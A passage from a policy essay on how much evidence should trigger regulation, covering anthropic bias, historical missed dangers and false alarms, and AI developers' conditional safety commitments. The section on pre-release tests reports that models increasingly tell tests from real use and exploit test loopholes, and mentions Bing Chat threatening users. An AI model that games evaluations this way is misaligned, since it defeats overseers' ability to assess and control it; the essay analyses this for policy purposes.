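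The paper also notes that different ways of representing initial ignorance can lead to conflicting recommendations. A common alternative to the assumption above, the Jeffreys prior, puts the shuttle's risk at 2%. One estimate stays about twice the other however long the clean record grows. The paper recommends using whatever else people know. For the shuttle, that would have included what the engineers knew about the seals in its booster rockets, one of which failed. So when the track record is short, a rule that admits only that record excludes the best evidence available.

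### Survivors looking back

People sometimes cite humanity's own survival, a much longer record, as evidence that natural catastrophes are rare. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this record is biased, because nobody can find an event in their own past that wiped out their species.

Their simplest model has two quantities. P is the chance that a catastrophe struck during some past period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives one. Among the histories that leave somebody to look back, the share containing a catastrophe is

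PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, then the catastrophe has happened in about 9% of the cases where humanity survives. Anyone who took 9% as the true chance of the catastrophe would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

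They recommend using evidence that doesn't depend on Earth's past, such as counts of asteroids near Earth or of exploding stars in other galaxies. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* similarly describes how to set an upper limit on the frequency of cosmic catastrophes without this bias.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument leaves out half of the calculation, because long survival is evidence of a low risk. For example, the chance of a huge volcanic eruption in each period might be either 50% or 10%, with 90% of eruptions killing all life on Earth. A period then passes without an eruption.

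| What the observer takes into account | If the chance is 50% | If the chance is 10% | Evidence favors the lower chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eruption, seen from the safety of Mars | 50% | 90% | 1.8 to 1 |
| No eruption, given that life on Earth survived | 91% | 99% | 1.09 to 1 |
| Life on Earth survived | 55% | 91% | 1.65 to 1 |

The second row shows that someone on Earth who takes survival for granted learns very little from the quiet period. But survival was also more likely under the lower chance, and multiplying the last two ratios gives 1.8 to 1 again. So on Thomas's view, people on Earth should learn as much from their history as a safe observer on Mars would.

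The disagreement is over whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Suppose ten centenarians share a diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but if a researcher chose them because they were centenarians, their survival is no evidence about the diet. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence that the diet is healthy. Ćirković and colleagues treat humanity like the first group, and Thomas treats it more like the second. Thomas's case seems stronger, since it would be odd for two observers with the same geological facts to disagree only because one of them was in danger. But his case requires assigning a probability to one's own existence, and some philosophers doubt that this makes sense.

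If Thomas is right, the physicists who cited the Earth's survival as evidence that a particle accelerator was safe had a better argument than their critics acknowledged. The dispute matters much less for a new technology because, as Ćirković and colleagues themselves note, deep history generally contains little information about hazards that people create. Even if survivors don't need to correct for the fact that they survived, ten years without a catastrophe still leave an upper bound of about 26% on the annual probability of one.

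### Tests before release

AI seems to offer a way around this shortage of trials. Nobody could test-fly the shuttle 3,000 times, but a developer can run a model through 3,000 test tasks in an afternoon. If the model never fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000.

That bound applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how AI systems behave in the world. An earlier edition, quoted by Casper and colleagues, explains that researchers always study a system in a setting that differs from the changing ones in which people will use it. Bengio and colleagues also report in 2026 that models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. The rule of three was not meant for this problem, because a surgeon's patients don't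 behave differently when someone is compiling statistics.

Even a modest failure of this kind can make a test useless. The test in the earlier calculations caught 80% of dangerous technologies and raised a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. If a quarter of the dangerous ones it would have caught behave well because they detect the test, it catches only 60%. The chance of danger after a clean result is then about 2.3%, still above the 2% threshold, so the government should restrict the technology whatever the result.

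Tests may also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many benchmarks, or standard tests, for harmlessness in AI systems mainly reflected a model's general capability. A developer could therefore report better safety scores for new models that had only become more capable.

Even a good test result can be inadequate for a widely used system. If people use a system a million times a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 means 1,000 failures a day. That is tolerable if each failure is a wrong restaurant recommendation, but not if each could help someone make a weapon. The number of trials needed without a failure, like the evidence threshold, depends on how bad a failure would be.

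Testing is still useful, because a failure is often good evidence of danger even when a pass is weak evidence of safety. But some of the evidence comes only from use, so "test it before release" and "wait until we know how it behaves in use" are less interchangeable than they sound.

### How the available evidence is skewed

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence on AI is skewed, so a policy that responds only to this evidence will neglect some risks. They object to which questions researchers study and which answers they release, not to evidence itself, and they describe science in its pure form as a neutral process. Rudner set the choice of problems aside because it comes before the scientific work begins. But that choice matters to a government waiting for evidence, since there will be no evidence about a problem that nobody studies.

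Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them, although other developers could have learned from one.

Selective disclosure can mislead even when every published result is accurate. Suppose a company runs the 80% test up to three times, with independent errors, and publishes only a passing result. A dangerous technology has a 49% chance of passing at least once. After seeing a published pass, an official who assumes the company ran a single test will put the chance of danger at 1.2% and permit the technology. The correct figure is 2.5%, high enough that the official should restrict it. To avoid this mistake, the official needs to know how many tests the company ran, but doesn't need a more advanced test.

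Ease of measurement skews the evidence too. It is fairly simple to check whether a language model openly insults a group of people, but harder to detect subtler associations in how it describes them. Harms without precedent are harder still to measure, because people can study them only through models, analogies and forecasts. Public health officials often look for randomized trials, while economic policymakers routinely accept theory and forecasts alongside data. A government that asked for randomized trials on extinction could never obtain them. So before anyone has studied the danger, the choice of what counts as evidence can determine how long a policy of waiting lasts.

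Finally, Casper and colleagues point to industry's role in research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. One study they cite found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some time worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Another examined 100 influential machine learning papers and found that they stressed performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. The last finding is weak evidence of bias in the results, because a paper about making a system faster can be honest even if it has no bearing on safety. It is better evidence of where researchers put their effort.

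Casper and colleagues also criticize the 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of the seventeen, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI firms, held company positions that the article didn't mention. A note added later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name the affiliations. The article should have disclosed these positions, but they don't refute its argument, which many people without such ties also accept.

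### What commenters send to regulators

If industry skews the evidence that reaches governments, we might expect companies to send officials many favorable studies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in public comments, which American agencies must invite before they make most rules. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, used a language model to extract the cited sources, and compared what different types of commenter cited.

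In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea that companies control regulators by supplying more technical information than anyone else. They add that companies' sparse citations conflict with industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

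That last criticism may be too broad. The study counts any company that commented as a business, and many of these companies may never have made such a call. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal and government sources more than twice as often as businesses did. The study's discussion section also says that businesses referred to their own research most often, but universities rank first in its figures. About 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

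More importantly, the study counts only what companies chose to cite. A company that found an alarming result and kept it quiet would look the same in the data as one that found nothing. The data also exclude lobbying and private meetings. So the findings are evidence against the view that industry influences policy by swamping regulators with information, but they don't address the worry that companies withhold information.

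### Where the two sides agree

The dispute over evidence-based policy has narrowed since 2024. Bommasani and his co-authors asked for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies and proposed four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues found the milestones easy to agree with but too vague to tell when they had been met, and worried that others could use such a program to delay action.

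In July 2025 Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, again including Arvind Narayanan, went much further. They accepted that calls for evidence have sometimes served as an excuse for inaction, and urged governments to help produce evidence faster while they wait for it. They said governments should encourage testing before release, require major developers to disclose their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers. A serious study of misuse requires trying to break a model's safeguards, which companies' terms of service often forbid, so the group proposed legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. This time the article listed several authors' company roles.

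Nearly all of this fits the program of Casper and colleagues, who think rules on how developers work and report should come early because evidence is scarce. Both groups want outside testing, incident reports, and disclosure to the public as well as to officials, and both would reject simply waiting for researchers to finish.

They still disagree about some methods. Bommasani's group wants governments to encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would let them require it, with an independent assessor. Bommasani's group also warns against relying entirely on computing power or cost to decide which developers a rule covers. Casper and colleagues accept that these are poor measures of danger, but think they may be the only workable ones until governments can evaluate systems well themselves.

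Bommasani's group recommends focusing on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing technology. If a search engine already provides the same dangerous information as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot prevents little harm, and governments might do more good by spending money on securing software or screening orders for biological materials. Casper and colleagues reply that any forecast of future marginal risk will be partly speculative, so they object to requiring knowledge of it before acting.

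Both points seem right, because they answer different questions. A restriction can prevent only the harm that the technology would have added, so the threshold formula should use marginal risk. But anyone who demands a well-established figure for marginal risk before adopting any measure has chosen a high evidence threshold without comparing the errors. The baseline also matters. If each of 20 successive models raised the chance of a catastrophe by a quarter of a percentage point, a regulator who compared each model only with the previous one would never see a marginal risk near 2%, even though together the models would have added 5 points. Comparing each model with the tools that existed before AI, as the search-engine example does, avoids this problem.

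### Laws that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would generate evidence without assuming that any particular risk is real. Some create institutions, such as a government institute that studies AI. Most require developers to document details such as what a system is for, how much computing power it used, what risks the developer found, what an independent assessor found, and whether there is a procedure for shutting the system down. Others protect whistleblowers, require reports of serious incidents, and let courts compare one developer's documents with those of its competitors.

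The emphasis on documents is meant to counter a perverse incentive. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers in writing, because an opponent in court can use an engineer's worried email against them. A company that looks hard for hazards and records them may thus be worse off than one that never looks. If the law requires every developer to investigate and keep records, ignorance protects a company less, and a company with thinner records than its rivals has to explain why. Developers might respond with long documents that reveal nothing, which is presumably why the list also includes outside assessment and comparison in court.

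One objection is that the measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that limits on what developers may build would burden them much more, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding parts. This reply is more reassuring about the largest companies than about a smaller one that has made no such promise and has fewer staff to write reports.

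The other objection is that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues grant that this happens, but say that it would happen here only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information about what it is consuming. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to be waiting for evidence, but people who oppose heavier regulation whatever the evidence shows, and so aren't waiting for it, would have no reason to accept it.

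In February 2025 Casper and colleagues checked how many of the 15 measures each of seven jurisdictions had adopted. Their entries add up as follows.

| | In place | Partly in place | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
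| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The American row covers only federal policy, so it understates what some developers there must now do. California enacted SB 53, which imposes disclosure duties, later the same year. None of the seven had given courts the power to compare developers' documents.

Measures like these may be unusually easy to agree on, even for people who disagree about the default and the odds. In the ten-year example, if the chance of danger is 5%, getting the result of an infallible test a year sooner saves 5 units under free use and 1.9 under restriction. If the chance is 1%, it saves 1 unit under free use and about 2 under restriction. A reporting duty with a burden of 0.2 units is therefore worthwhile in all four cases if it brings the answer forward by three months.

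The list is harder to call even-handed. Almost every item on it collects evidence of harm, and none requires anyone to record the benefits people lose when a government restricts a safe system. That imbalance may be justified where AI is in free use, because companies already have much more reason to publicize the benefits than the dangers. When AI is restricted, the missing evidence is more likely to be about the patients or customers who went without it. A government that keeps a technology off the market while it waits for evidence would need a different list, starting with a requirement that its own officials report what people lose because of the restriction.

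## What past delays and past false alarms cost

It is hard to tell from history whether waiting or acting early has done more harm. Missed dangers leave evidence such as patients, lawsuits and death certificates, but the harm from a needless restriction is mostly the loss of benefits that never had a chance to occur.

The best-known attempt to assess the cost of past delays is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of 14 case studies published in 2001. The editors chose well-known hazards that people understood well enough by then to judge how governments had handled them. Each author had to say when the first credible scientific warning came, what the authorities did, what their action or inaction cost, and what others could learn from it. Most had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, for example, who discovered the ozone hole,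 wrote about the ozone layer. A second volume followed in 2013, with 20 case studies on subjects such as leaded petrol and mercury poisoning, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD 2013).

All fourteen original cases are missed dangers. The editors also wanted false alarms and invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none they thought suitable. So the first volume can show how missed dangers happen and how much harm they do, but not whether they do more harm than false alarms.

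### Asbestos

Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, date the first warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry that one of his patients claimed to be the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked the patient's claim, though an official could probably have traced the nine other workers within weeks. Murray also said that employers were now taking trouble to control the dust, and the inquiry did not recognize asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. Good's theorem does not justify the government's waiting, because the government was not looking for evidence in the meantime.

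A proper study of 363 asbestos workers in 1930 found that about a quarter had asbestosis, a lung disease, as did 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job. Britain introduced dust controls the next year. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year, after finding earlier exposure in 45 of 47 cases. The British government did not decide to ban white asbestos, the last type in use there, until 1998. Gee and Greenberg cite a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years.

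Some of those deaths were due to weak enforcement rather than to waiting for evidence. After 1931 the British government accepted that the dust was dangerous, but it brought only two prosecutions under its rules before 1969. Requiring less evidence before acting would not have helped workers whose employers could ignore the law.

Evidence about the cancers, though, was slow to emerge, because asbestos-related lung cancer takes 20 to 25 years to appear and mesothelioma about 40. By the time a study found harm, factories had often reduced the dust, so the results described past conditions, and nobody could measure the risk of the new ones for another two decades. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". With a hazard like this, someone who insists on evidence about current conditions could wait forever.

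The death toll also leaves out the benefits of asbestos. Works in Progress' *The asbestos times* describes how it was used for fireproofing in the fast-growing cities of the late nineteenth century, which were full of wood and open flames. This presumably saved some lives. That is a fair defense of using asbestos in 1900, but it is a weaker defense of European imports, which peaked in the mid-1970s, a decade after most experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma.

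### The ozone layer

Governments moved much faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned them in aerosols in 1977, several years before most of Europe took similar action. Farman's team reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in 1987.

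Whether thirteen years is slow depends on the standard. The European Environment Agency treats ozone depletion as a late lesson, while *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* calls the same history an "immediate global response" in its subtitle.

The early American ban was also cheap. Pielke points out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that the first limits covered nonessential uses, which businesses and consumers could give up at little or no cost, and left uses without substitutes for later. The science then became more uncertain for several years as researchers discovered how complicated the problem was, so waiting for the uncertainty to shrink would have delayed action further. This history supports setting a lower evidence threshold for light measures than for heavy ones, which also follows from the threshold formula.

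The harm from the delay is harder to estimate than it is for asbestos, because the treaty prevented most of what people feared. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman credited the apparent escape to "good fortune rather than good judgement". If he was right, the outcome makes the delay look safer than it was.

### Calls for more proof

The directors of the company that owned Doll's factory tried to stop him from publishing his results. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe related tactics in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In Casper and colleagues' summary of the book, industries in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change promoted biased research and kept telling the public there was not yet enough evidence to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco opposed any action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred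 Singer argued that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

Casper and colleagues print these remarks next to a passage from the letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. They are hard to tell apart. But a sincere request for evidence would sound the same, and the people making one are sometimes right. The makers of saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had as much reason as cigarette companies to question studies linking their product to cancer, and scientists now generally agree that saccharin causes cancer in rats but not in people.

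A company's call for more proof is weak evidence of danger if the company would make it whether or not its product was dangerous. Suppose every maker of a dangerous product calls for more proof, and so do 90% of the makers of safe ones. Hearing the call should then raise the probability of danger from 5% to only about 5.5%. Hiding a study is much stronger evidence. If 20% of companies with dangerous products hide a study, and only 1% of companies with safe ones do, discovering a hidden study should raise the probability from 5% to about 51%.

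Some industries have used doubt as a business strategy, which is a good reason to distrust research they control and to pay for independent studies. This strategy also helps explain why some disputes lasted decades after the evidence was strong. It doesn't refute the argument that a particular restriction needs better evidence, because a person with a bad motive can still make a good argument. Campaigners can also have motives for exaggerating a danger.

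### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for the false alarms that the first volume lacked. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry and elsewhere, and collected 88 examples that someone had called excessive regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real.

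Only four of the 88 passed. The full list breaks down like this:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
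| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

This striking result shows how often critics' accusations held up. Measuring how often precaution goes wrong would instead require starting with a list of precautionary measures. The unsettled cases could also change the result considerably. Among the cases with a clear verdict of "real" or "false", one in eight was a false alarm. If regulators had acted in all 32 unsettled cases and half of those risks proved unreal, the totals would be 20 false alarms and 44 real risks.

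In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticized an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He welcomed the idea but objected that, under the review's criteria, a risk could be classed as real without any demonstrated harm. He argued that some entries treated deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are few.

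Their standard also makes a false alarm hard to confirm. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans, because showing that something is harmless takes so much evidence. A restriction can make this even harder, since few people are exposed and nobody has much reason to pay for studies of a product that is no longer sold. In such cases, a needless restriction may stay in the "unsettled" row indefinitely.

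Only one of the four confirmed cases, food irradiation, involved keeping a product off the market. The saccharin rule required a warning label. The other two were active programs. In 1971 American officials planned for extra corn planting because they expected a crop disease to return in force, and in 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

The swine flu program began after twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed at least 40 million people. One member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but others thought distributing it would then take too long. The pandemic never came, and about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials halted the program over a rare nerve disorder, Guillain-Barré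 syndrome. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disorder was more common among vaccinated people.

The decision may still have been reasonable, since good decisions can lead to false alarms as well as missed dangers. The program and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $224 million, while the 1957 flu pandemic had caused about $7 billion in losses and 70,000 deaths. Counting only money, and assuming the vaccine could have prevented half of such a loss, the program was worth its eventual cost if the chance of a pandemic was above about 6%. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the program was an overreaction given what scientists knew at the time.

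Hansen and Tickner are less convincing when they suggest that false alarms tend to be short-lived. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and did not approve irradiation for spices until 1983. Hansen and Tickner think the harm was small because better hygiene could achieve the same thing, but they also cite an estimate that irradiating a tenth of America's poultry would save up to $50 million a year.

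### Caution about real dangers

A restriction can also do more harm than good when the danger is real, and the review doesn't count such cases as false alarms. For example, it lists "DDT and malaria" as a real risk, but a harmful pesticide can still prevent more deaths than it causes where mosquitoes spread malaria.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and replaced their output with fossil fuels. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated roughly 1,300 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014, more than they attributed to the accident itself. A later version appeared in a journal in 2021 as *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*.

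Whether the shutdown was a mistake depends on the risk of another accident, since closing the reactors could not save anyone from the one that had already happened. If a second accident would have killed 10,000 people, the shutdown saved lives on balance only if it removed at least a 13% chance of one over those four years. That seems high, and the threshold would be higher still if the estimate included deaths from burning more fossil fuel. Officials may have thought the risk was that high just after a disaster, but people who defended the shutdown as simply the safe choice were ignoring those who could not afford to heat their homes.

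In March 2021, more than a dozen European countries suspended use of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots. The European Medicines Agency concluded within days that the benefits outweighed the risks, and later listed the clots as a very rare side effect. By the end of March, British regulators had counted 19 deaths from such clots after about 20 million doses, or roughly one per million.

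Suppose a pause leaves a million people unprotected for a week, and one in 1,000 of them catches COVID-19 as a result. If one in 100 of those infected dies, the pause causes ten deaths. If only one in 20,000 dies, as might be true of young adults, it causes less than one. The pause prevents clots only if the evidence changes what people receive afterwards. That happened in several countries, which resumed the vaccine for older people and gave younger people a different one. The pause was therefore probably too cautious for older people, though it may have been right for younger people.

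Drug regulators constantly face this problem. Waiting for evidence served Americans well in the early 1960s, when Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Congress then required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists questioned how much of the fall the law had caused, since fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too.

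Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat later compared the harm from approving a useless drug with the harm from rejecting a good one. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that about 25% would be better for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had few treatments, but that even 2.5% was too lenient for prostate cancer. A patient who dies while a good drug is under review is recorded as a cancer death, so the regulator hears much more about the bad drugs it approves than the good ones it delays.

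### The recombinant DNA pause

Early restrictions can be lifted, though some people fear they won't be. Biologists lifted one they had placed on their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease or antibiotic resistance.

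In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded rules. Most experiments could resume with containment that matched their estimated risk, while the most dangerous stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. In one test, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus.

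The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, so it probably did little harm, though the rules that followed slowed some research for longer. The pause also had unusual advantages. The scientists who accepted it wanted to resume their work, so they had a strong incentive to produce the missing evidence, and they could do so safely in contained laboratories. A funding agency could then change its guidelines without new legislation. Japan's reactors had none of these advantages, and neither would a technology whose risks appear only after millions of people use it.

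The lack of accidents doesn't prove that the pause was unnecessary either, since containment might have prevented them. Hansen and Tickner's list doesn't include the pause, and they might have had trouble classifying it if it had.

### What the record can support

Even a complete list of mistakes would not show which habit causes the greater loss. Imagine 1,000 technologies like the one in the ten-year example, of which 50 are dangerous. If governments leave them all in free use, there are 50 catastrophes and a loss of 50,000 units, whereas if they restrict them all, there are 950 false alarms and a loss of 19,000 units. Restriction causes the smaller loss here, although it is wrong 19 times as often.

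Now suppose that only 10 are dangerous. Free use then loses 10,000 units, less than the 19,800 lost under restriction. Historians could fill a book like *Late lessons from early warnings* in either case, because even here there would be ten catastrophes, each with an early warning that somebody ignored.

Researchers are probably less likely to write about warnings that officials were right to ignore. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, large studies found no link, and ten of the original authors later withdrew their support for the findings. Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, this wasn't a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. But it is a case where waiting for evidence while keeping the vaccine in use succeeded. A better test would collect every warning of a certain strength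 from, say, 1980 and track whether each proved correct.

In the existing record, long delay has sometimes done great harm when a warning was credible and a cheap measure was available, such as controlling dust in asbestos factories or replacing CFCs in spray cans. In those cases, early action would have been worthwhile even for someone quite worried about false alarms. When the restriction itself can kill, as with medicines and electricity, the record does not support either acting early or waiting in general.

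The record is even weaker evidence of how often global catastrophes would occur or how much harm they would do, because none of these cases became one. Asbestos killed a great many people, but others survived to count the deaths and change the law. The record is more useful as evidence of how quickly governments respond. Britain introduced its first asbestos rules 33 years after Deane's warning. Even the Montreal Protocol, which some people call an immediate response, came 13 years after the CFC warning, while the catastrophe in the ten-year example would strike within a decade.

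## Deciding in advance which evidence will trigger action

Britain took 33 years to act on the first warning about asbestos, and Lofgren asked for further study of AI without specifying what finding would be enough to act on. A conditional commitment, which is a promise made in advance to take a specific action if specific evidence appears, could help with both problems. The people making it have to decide what evidence counts, how strong it must be, what action it will trigger, and who judges whether the condition has been met.

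People can sometimes agree on such a promise even if they disagree about how bad the two errors are. With the immediate 80% test from the earlier calculations, the chance of danger is about 30% after an alarm and about 1.2% after a clean result. An official who puts the catastrophe at 1,000 units would restrict the technology if the chance of danger exceeded 2%, and one who puts it at 100 units would restrict it above 17%. Both would restrict it after an alarm and permit it after a clean result, so they could sign the same promise before the test. But if the result took a year, they would still want opposite defaults in the meantime.

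AI developers have made many promises of this kind. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) presents them as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing new technology unnecessarily. In the form it describes, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment if needed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts policies from twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The earliest policy dates from September 2023.

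### From test to safeguard at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Each kind of capability has two thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. One way to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. The process from test to safeguard works roughly as follows:

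1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a model before deploying it. Each test has a score, chosen in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation.
3. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. A model at the Critical level needs them during development as well.
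4. The group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. Its framework required the company to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them.

The group makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, so a high test score does not trigger action by itself. This is sensible insofar as tests are unreliable. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. But the group uses its discretion after the results are in, when the company knows which product a strict reading would delay. The framework is therefore clearer about who decides and what action follows than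 about how much evidence is enough.

### When nobody can rule out the danger

A commitment also has to cover inconclusive tests. A developer can promise to act when evidence shows that a model is dangerous, or when evidence can't rule out danger.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use for weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to require them, but could no longer clearly rule that out. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks online, as High in biology and chemistry, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December the company was planning as though each new model might pose a High risk.

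In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same approach to a higher threshold. It said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

The two standards lead to different policies in the ten-year example. A government that restricts the technology only when it is 95% sure of the danger needs three alarms in a row, because the first raises the estimated chance of danger to 30%, the second to 77% and the third to 96%. If it can run the test only once, it will never restrict the technology, and its expected loss is 50 units. A government that restricts unless the test lowers the estimated chance of danger below 2% has an expected loss of 11.9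 units.

But "ruled out" also needs a numerical threshold. If it means a chance below 1%, a single clean result isn't enough, so the government restricts the technology whatever the test finds and loses 19 units. If it means a chance of zero, no test could lift the restriction.

Acting on a danger that nobody can rule out makes more sense when the action gives up little. Suppose safeguards would lose 2 units of value if the technology is safe and prevent half of the harm if it is dangerous. They are then worth installing if the probability of danger is above 2/502, or about 0.4%, which is still the case after one clean result but not after two. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent fit this pattern, since both companies released their products with extra safeguards and gave up relatively little. Halting the development of a Critical model gives up much more, so the same reasoning justifies it only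 if the probability of danger is higher or the possible harm is much worse.

### A pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, summarized this as a promise to stop building models that the company couldn't control. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026.

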